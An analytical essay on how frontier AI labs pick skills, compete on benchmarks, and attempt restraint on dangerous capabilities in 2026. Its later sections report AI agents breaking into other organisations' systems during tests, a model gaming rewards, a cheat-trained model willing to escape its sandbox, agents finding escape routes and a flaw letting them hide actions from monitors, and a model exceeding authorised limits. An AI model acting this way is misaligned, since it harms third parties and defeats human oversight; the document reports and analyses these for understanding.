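- Labs with similar budgets should spend the most on the same few markets, in roughly similar proportions.
- Labs should use similar methods where unusual ones are expensive to try.
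- When more labs enter a field, they should shift towards projects that bring quick results.
- Skills that are hard to grade or hard to charge for should get less work than their value to society would justify.

The contest model also predicts that when one of two evenly matched labs spends much more on a skill, the other should spend slightly less on it. If one of the two labs that spend 60, 30 and 10 raises an extra 30 and spends it all on office work, the other's best response is to cut its own spending on office work from 30 to about 27 and move most of the difference to coding. So if a lab increases its spending on a skill after a rival pulls ahead, as OpenAI seems to have done with coding, the proportional contest can't explain it by itself. The lab may have learned from the rival that the market was larger than it thought, or it may fear losing customers across all its products.

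Several of the models' assumptions are doubtful for AI labs. For example, the contest model keeps the size of each market fixed, so one lab can gain only what the other loses. But better coding models have probably created a lot of new demand, so two labs can both gain by improving. This makes staying in a market more attractive than the calculations imply.

A lab's budget can also change. Anthropic raised money on the strength of its growth, so a visible lead in one skill may help a lab pay for work on the next. A lab might then concentrate on one skill first and broaden later, which none of the simple models here would predict.

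The assumption most likely to fail is that money spent on one skill affects only that skill. If coding practice also improves office work, a lab should spend more on coding than the coding market alone would justify, and it may need to spend less on office work. A lab could then become good at many skills by concentrating its spending on a few. We can use the economic models to work out how a lab should divide its targeted budget only if we already know how much each skill helps the others, and researchers have measured that mainly in small AI models.

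## Do rival labs chase the same skills in practice?

In the simplest contest model, two labs with similar budgets spend the most on the same few markets. Outsiders can't check this prediction against spending on individual skills, but they can see what each lab releases, when, and which test results it advertises. By that evidence, the leading labs overlap heavily in coding and office work, and much less in video, music and robotics. It is harder to say whether they overlap because they watch one another.

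### Who released what, and how soon others followed

The table covers four skills and takes its dates from the labs' own announcements. A research agent searches the web for several minutes or longer and writes a report with sources. A command-line coding agent edits and runs programs on the user's computer.

| Skill | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI (o1-preview), 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek (R1-Lite-Preview), 69 days later | Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), 98 days later |
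| Research agents | Google (Deep Research), 11 December 2024 | OpenAI (deep research), 53 days later | Anthropic (Research), 125 days later |
| Command-line coding agents | Anthropic (Claude Code), 24 February 2025 | OpenAI (Codex CLI), 51 days later | Google (Gemini CLI), 121 days later |
| Gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2 days later | DeepSeek (DeepSeekMath-V2), 131 days later |

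Such short intervals do not prove that the followers copied, as the mathematics olympiad shows. Contestants sat the exam in mid-July, so no lab could have announced a result much earlier, and the two days between the announcements were far too short to train a model in response. Google had also been working on the problem for at least a year, and in 2024 its custom models had solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. For 2025 it trained a version of Gemini on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI said it had relied on general-purpose methods. The two labs reached the same score at about the same time, apparently by partly different methods.

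The other intervals could also arise without copying. Suppose three labs work on the same idea independently and each finishes at a random moment within the same eight months. On average, the second lab will finish two months after the first, and the third will finish four months after the first. The average intervals in the table are 44 and 119 days, or about one and a half and four months. Labs could easily finish this close together because they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

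But short intervals between releases don't rule out imitation. In November 2023, ten months before o1-preview came out, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a secret reasoning project called Q*. A rival could have started work then and released its own model a few weeks after OpenAI's. Telling imitation from parallel invention requires knowing when each lab began, which labs rarely announce.

The table also makes the labs look more alike than they are, because it includes only skills that at least three of them ended up offering. The order depends on the definitions too. Anthropic was late to coding agents if we count Jules, which Google showed to selected testers in December 2024, and Devin, which the startup Cognition presented nine months before that.

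Executives' statements about their rivals are better evidence of a chase than the dates are. Brockman's account of how OpenAI set up a team to catch up in practical coding is one example. Google made a similar admission in July 2026, when it named coding as an area where it needed to improve (9to5Google, 2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company wanted to compete where the frontier would be when Gemini 4 came out, and was applying a lot of its compute to that. Two months later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Google must have started on Argon well before July. If Pichai's description is right, a lab aims at where it expects its rivals to be, so it can respond to a competitor's product before that product exists.

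Labs also seem to compete over the timing and price of releases. On 18 November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model alongside Antigravity, a platform for coding agents. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.1 and a specialised coding model. Six days after Google's announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced a model that it called the best in the world for coding, agents and computer use. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also cut the price by two thirds compared with Opus 4.1, to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. None of these labs could have built its model within days in response to the others, but they could easily have changed a price or release date.

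### What three launches in September 2026 measured

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each announced a major model in September 2026. The table shows some of the tests behind their claims.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, others | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierSWE v2 |
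| Office work | AutomationBench, internal tests | AutomationBench, GDPval-AA | Vals Index |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, GPQA Diamond, others | Terminal-Bench-Science | Science and mathematics tests |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, others | Tests in the system card | CWE-bench v1 |

The Astra column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. For Opus 5.5, Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) gives four of the main results, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers cybersecurity. The Argon tests appear in Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. All three labs also claim progress in computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen.

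OpenAI also reported on several skills, including genetics, medicinal chemistry and reading sheet music, that have no obvious counterpart among the main results of the other two launches. On a test of transcribing string quartets, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Few customers are likely to have asked for this skill, so a lab evidently doesn't report only the skills that sell. Google put more emphasis on understanding long videos and other media, where it says Argon leads.

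The labs can all claim to lead in coding because they can choose among several tests. Opus 5.5 won on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complicated command-line tasks, with 66.4% to Astra's 57.9%. Argon trailed there but beat Astra by 77.9% to 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software engineering tasks. On FrontierSWE v2, Astra scored 65.5%, ahead of Argon. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* counts two wins for Argon in four coding benchmarks, so Hindustan Times' description of it as "consistently leading" in agentic coding is too generous.

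A smaller Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, shows how different the tests are. In OpenAI's table, it scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, almost level with Astra, but 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a third of Astra's score. Two labs can therefore both invest in coding and end up with models that are good at different things. Counting shared benchmarks shows which fields labs care about, but not how similar their training is.

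The leading models have similar scores on tests of office work and security. The Vals Index combines finance, coding, legal and tax tasks and weights them by each sector's share of American GDP. Argon scored 68.9% on it, Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and Astra scored 63.1%. On CWE-bench, a test of fixing security weaknesses, Argon, Astra and the SpaceXAI model Grok 4.7 all scored 68%, and Opus 5.5 scored 67%. We would expect such close results if well-funded labs all spend heavily on a skill, but they could also mean that general training brings every lab's models to about the same level.

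### Why tests attract effort

A skill with a respected test is easier to advertise than one without, so labs have a reason to spend more on it than customers would want. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into the others, a strong reward for a measurable task draws effort away from the rest.

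To apply this to a lab, suppose customers care equally about two skills, and each skill's value to them is the square root of the effort the lab puts into it. With 10 units of effort, the lab serves them best by spending 5 on each, for a total value of 4.47. But only one skill has a test, and because buyers can see the score, the lab's income depends on that skill four times as heavily. The lab will then spend 9.4 on the tested skill and 0.6 on the other. The value to customers falls to 3.84, a loss of 14%. (These numbers are invented.)

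Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer can do better by weakening the reward for the measurable task, for example by paying a fixed salary. But nobody sets the rewards in the AI market, where buyers, journalists and investors read the same tables of test scores. Labs neglect untested skills less if there is transfer, meaning that practising the tested skills also improves the untested ones.

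One well-known case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few labs could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%.

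Private testing can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others, because each measured score contains some random error. If a lab tests 27 equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of 10 points, the lab would gain about 20 points on the leaderboard without having a better model, at least until new votes corrected the score.

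Meta also entered a chat-optimised version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. The experimental version ranked second, while the released one ranked around 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and an executive denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Arena's operators said Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected, and changed the policy. They also disputed some of Singh and colleagues' findings, pointing out that any lab could submit several versions.

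Public votes play a much smaller part in the launches of September 2026, and OpenAI's table for Astra contains none. Labs now mostly report tests in which a model has to finish a piece of work, and outsiders can check some of the results. Zapier, which sells business automation software, itself ran AutomationBench on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives two Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for the older Opus 5, 52.3% from the company's own test and 51.8% from the public leaderboard. The difference is well within the margin of error.

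Labs can still raise their scores in many ways without building a better model. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using its own software settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard setup. OpenAI says its settings match real use more closely and don't target the puzzles. That may well be true, but comparing OpenAI's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard setup would be misleading.

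Old test material can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI suspected that its models had already seen some of the software weaknesses in ExploitBench, so it made a new version using weaknesses from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The scores may have fallen because the new version is harder. Still, the original test made Sol look much closer to Astra than it was.

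A lab's model can also match a rival's by using more output tokens per task. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts Argon level with Astra at 53 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, but Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Argon cost less because Google was offering a 50% discount, and at the normal price it would cost about a fifth more than Astra.

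Such an index gives labs a shared target. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index. Three of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and a version of AutomationBench, are among the four benchmarks that Mynavi News lists for Opus 5.5. Anthropic warned when it launched Opus 5.5 that small differences in scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real work.

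All this makes it hard to judge Chen's claim that OpenAI doesn't try to catch up with other labs on benchmarks. OpenAI clearly follows its rivals' scores, since its table for Astra has columns for three Claude models and one Gemini model. But it also published results that Astra lost, such as on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, where Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also improved on Sol very unevenly, rising from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science but only from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE. A lab that cared mainly about winning popular coding tests would probably have different results.

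Chen could be right about benchmarks even if rivals influence what OpenAI works on. OpenAI says Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", the same market that Anthropic and Google are pursuing. A lab that pursues customers who use a competitor's product will end up working on the same skills as that competitor, whether or not it cares about test scores.

### Labs and companies that do fewer things

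Anthropic is the clearest example of specialisation among the leading labs. It led with coding when it launched Opus 4.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) both led with coding and knowledge work. Anthropic's typical customer is a business that writes software or handles a lot of documents.

Google works on a much wider range of products than Anthropic. Besides language models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini* lists Nano Banana for images, Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds and a family of models for robots. Anthropic's models can read images and charts, but Anthropic has no comparable line of image, video or music generators.

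This partly fits the prediction that labs with smaller budgets concentrate on fewer skills. Google has been rich throughout, while Anthropic started with much less money. But Anthropic is no longer poor, and its models still don't generate videos. As its budget has grown, it has added skills that its existing models can learn, such as financial analysis, slide making and computer use, but apparently few if any that need a separate model. This looks more like the distinction Brockman drew between those two kinds of skills.

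Smaller labs don't all behave as predicted either. MiniMax builds video models as well as language models on a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget. DeepSeek, also much smaller than the American leaders, has concentrated on language models but trains them for many skills. A small lab might choose an unusual field because its rivals are weaker there, as the poorer commander does in the Blotto game. That would explain MiniMax's video models better than a rule that poorer labs make fewer kinds of product. Budget looks like one influence among several, though there are few labs to compare.

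The companies that focus most narrowly often don't train a frontier model. Harvey sells AI for legal work, and Cognition sells the coding agent Devin. OpenAI quotes both as early users of Astra. Cognition built Astra into Devin's harness on launch day and says the model immediately improved Devin's software testing. These companies specialise in the software around the model, tests for their own field and knowledge of their customers. They benefit from a lab's general training without paying to pretrain a model themselves, but the lab that supplies them can also become their competitor.

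In media, a specialist is more likely to need its own model. Runway trains models for video, ElevenLabs for speech and Midjourney for images. General labs probably have less of an advantage in media, because improving a language model doesn't automatically improve video generation. If OpenAI shuts down its video generator and Anthropic doesn't release one, a video specialist has fewer strong rivals, although it still has to compete with Google.

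### Why coding and AI research come first

Companies pay a lot for coding, and a program can check much of the work. A few other skills share these advantages, but labs also use coding heavily themselves, which is true of almost no other skill. A model that writes better code can help its developers build the next model.

If better coding had made Anthropic's research compute 5% more productive in the first half of 2026, the gain would have been worth about $300 million without any extra sales, based on Tom's Hardware's estimate of that compute. A lab that looked only at sales would therefore underinvest in coding. Such productivity gains also help explain why a lab would want its model to be good at AI research, a skill with far fewer outside customers.

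Zvi Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's S-1 filing in his newsletter thezvi and concluded that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that builds better AI. As he reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies have to warn investors in such a filing about anything that could go wrong, so the warning may sound more dramatic than Anthropic's actual view. But it does show that Anthropic connects this skill directly with competition.

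OpenAI similarly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

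Several of Anthropic's own measurements suggest rapid progress. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

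Anthropic has since started an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These estimates need outside checks because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

There is much less evidence that AI development as a whole has sped up this much. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity. In March 2026, 130 of its research staff compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card reported that the company's measures still showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that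 it could attribute to AI. The card also rated the model as far from replacing research scientists and engineers.

These results are consistent. Suppose writing code accounts for half the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes that half eight times faster. Development then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 56% of the original time, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed, because researchers would still have to decide what to try and then wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. A 1.8-fold speed-up would still be very valuable to a lab, so AI can have a large effect without producing a sustained doubling.

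In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. The agents did extremely well on the part of research that a program can grade, which is also the part RL trains best.

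If a lab sells a model that speeds up AI research, its rivals can use it to speed up their own work. The lab can keep some of the advantage by using a new model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has safeguards that sometimes redirect customers' requests about developing frontier language models from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5. It presents this as a safety measure, though it would also keep competitors from getting the full benefit of its best model for AI research.

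### What customers use the models for

Usage data seem to support a simpler explanation, that labs choose the same skills because customers want them. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, finds that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of usage, although only 4% of American workers have such jobs. Management accounts for about 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs.

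Ordinary conversations with Claude cover a wider range of uses. In the chat and Cowork products (Cowork is for office tasks), code and technical work makes up about a sixth of the results, explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, and personal or practical guidance 11%. About 35% of these conversations are personal on weekdays, and almost half at weekends. These figures exclude Claude Code, where most of the programming presumably happens.

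Counts of conversations understate how much coding matters to a lab that charges by the token. Conversations in which people build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Building one app can therefore use about as many tokens as 15 explanations. Programmers also tend to choose more expensive models. Opus is used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

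However, how people use Claude depends partly on what Anthropic has invested in. Programmers choose Claude because it is good at code, and Anthropic built Claude Code for them. Hardly anyone uses Claude to make a film, but that is weak evidence of how many people want to make one. If Anthropic based its budget on these figures, it would put more money into coding, attract more programmers and then find that coding made up an even larger share of use in the next report.

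*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the size of this effect. It found that only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were about programming. The studies count different things and cover different years, so the true difference may be smaller than it looks. Even so, two general-purpose assistants with broadly similar abilities attracted very different kinds of work. A lab deciding which skill to add next would learn more from requests its model handles badly, or from customers who leave for a competitor, than from what its current customers already do.

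## Can a lab hold back on a skill that its rivals pursue?

Some skills are dangerous as well as useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and those who exploit them, and a model that can answer detailed questions about viruses might help someone make a biological weapon. A lab that worries about a skill can leave it out of training, train it but restrict who uses it, or slow all its development until it has better safeguards. Leaving a skill out costs little if few customers want it. Restricting access loses some sales, and a general slowdown delays everything the lab sells.

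### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A lab can remove dangerous text before pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small model to score each document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text.

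Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless skills didn't drop significantly. But the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of weapons that the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a classifier then reviewed some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they still did poorly on questions about biological threats after further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Safeguards added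 after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much of this training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or lets it look up. O'Brien and colleagues think a lab that keeps its weights private might benefit from this. The lab could leave the knowledge out of the model and give trusted users a database that contains it, so legitimate biologists would lose less.

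More recent work suggests that filtering can be much more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models, though even the largest was far smaller than frontier models.

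A lab gives up little by filtering out knowledge that is easy to separate from the rest and that few customers would pay for. Knowledge of weapons mostly fits this description. Medical knowledge is also easy to separate, but a lab whose model lacked it would lose many customers. Hacking skill is harder to separate. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from general improvements in areas such as coding, and no leading lab would give those up.

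It is hard to tell how much labs filter their training data. OpenAI says it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weights model, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big labs could certainly filter this way, "and who knows if they do it". Rivals can't easily check either, so one lab's filtering puts little pressure on the others to follow.

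### Suspending risky practice

A lab can also pause training on a skill. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test.

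Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect models trying to escape. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic doesn't say which skills the paused environments trained, so we can't tell whether the company fell behind in any of them.

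Anthropic had interrupted its work before these incidents became known. In February it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's RL training because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

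Some of this work probably also improved the product. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its sandbox (an isolated test system) and attack other companies' systems to get a high score. Customers wouldn't want that model either, so a lab has a commercial reason to fix such environments even without outside pressure.

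### Selling a skill to only a few customers

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be very good at cybersecurity and then restricted access to the skill. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. By 1 September, OpenAI was convinced that it had. At this level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

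OpenAI released Astra two days later but reserved most of its advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend access to more defenders.

OpenAI loses some business because of these limits. Fortune reports that the company considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Still, a lab gives up much less by restricting a skill than by not training it. The few customers who get this skill may include the most valuable ones, and OpenAI can still use Astra to defend its own systems.

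Restricted access also protects against fewer dangers. It keeps most criminals away from the skill, but not all of them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Restricting access also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving inside the lab, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools during development as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. At that rate, monitoring $1 billion of inference would cost another $200 million, and the lab would keep paying for as long as it used the model.

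### Slowing everything

Anthropic once promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI has paused training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The second pause began around 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to get limited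 access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents probing government sites.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. During the pause, it had let teams of agents attack its research systems, and they found several ways out, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the repairs.

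OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI may have lost the lead for a while as a result. In late October, thezvi wrote in a review of Anthropic's stock market filing that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

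A pause probably hurts a lab more through lost time than through idle chips. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 works out to about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the first pause had left a tenth of that idle, the loss would have been $190 million, though OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. For the four skills whose release dates we compared earlier, the second lab released its version an average of 44 days after the first, so a 25-day delay could plausibly decide which lab comes first.

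### How a race can reduce safety

In the contest models described earlier, labs choose how much to spend. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead let them choose how much safety to give up. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

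score = c − s

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

When two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know nobody's capability, not even their own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.01, and winning is worth 0.5, so it would gain 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases the risk of disaster would rise by 0.01, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so extra risk reduces a team's expected payoff by less, and safety falls to 0.2.

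The model gives these probabilities of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the race is. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could overtake it only by taking no precautions, which would certainly cause a disaster. Anthropic's new policy is similar in that it makes a pause depend on having a significant lead.

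More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, meaning that capability matters much more than recklessness. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

The model assumes a single race with a single prize, but AI labs release new systems again and again, and a lab that comes second can still sell its product. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and never make its AI more attractive. But many customers want agents that stay within their instructions, and a break-in can bring lawsuits and new regulation. These differences give labs more reason to be careful than the teams in the model have. Another difference adds risk, because only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas several labs now run powerful AI systems at the same time, and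 each of them could cause one.

The result about knowledge also isn't an argument against inspections, because the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but can't make binding agreements about safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could help teams escape the equilibrium.

### Did rivalry prevent restraint in 2026?

One can read the events of 2026 as evidence that no lab can hold back alone. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and cited competitors' positions as a condition. Anthropic and OpenAI took their biggest steps to hold back only after their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and both resumed most training within weeks. OpenAI put Astra on sale two days after calling it Critical. In a post quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving says the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and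 Anthropic are all very competitive, and each thinks it would be safest if he got there first.

During the same events, labs also accepted delays despite competition from rivals. OpenAI held back its largest training run and later a finished model. Its second pause began two days before Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and hadn't ended when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic froze its RL environments in April, months before anyone knew about the break-ins, and said around the same time that it wouldn't release Mythos publicly, as Gizmodo reported.

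The second reading seems right about short delays. If competition made any unilateral pause impossible, OpenAI wouldn't have stopped training twice in three months. But the summer was a fairly easy test, because the two labs' pauses probably overlapped and each may not have fallen far behind the other. A lab might also pause out of self-interest, since another break-in could harm it more than a few weeks' delay.

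There is much less evidence of lasting restraint. The knowledge that labs filter out has few legitimate buyers, OpenAI still sells Astra's cyber skills to selected customers, and the training pauses ended. None of these cases shows a leading lab permanently giving up a lucrative skill because it considered the skill too dangerous.

### Coordination and the cost of slowing down

Labs could slow down together if each could verify that the others were doing the same. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for this, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside labs, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman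 promised that OpenAI would too, according to the news agency ANI. thezvi interprets Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that the company won't take the other steps alone.

Competing companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, or at least look as if they are protecting their profits. Altman said he wanted an approach that "does not feel like collusion among the frontier labs". Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism. Both conditions probably require a government to take part.

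Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give up large benefits. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, while testing the company's defences. Some flaws stay open longer if defenders have to wait for such a model. As an invented example, suppose a model would bring $1 billion a week in benefits. A two-week delay would give up $2 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A lab deciding alone would weigh this differently, because it would lose revenue during the delay but bear only part of the cost of a disaster.

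The other objection is that a slowdown lets someone less careful take the lead, so a delay could increase the total risk even if it made one lab's model safer. In American politics this is mostly an argument about China. Transformer expects the argument to weaken because China's government faces the same dangers and will also want to restrict its most powerful models, but admits that this may be "hopelessly optimistic".

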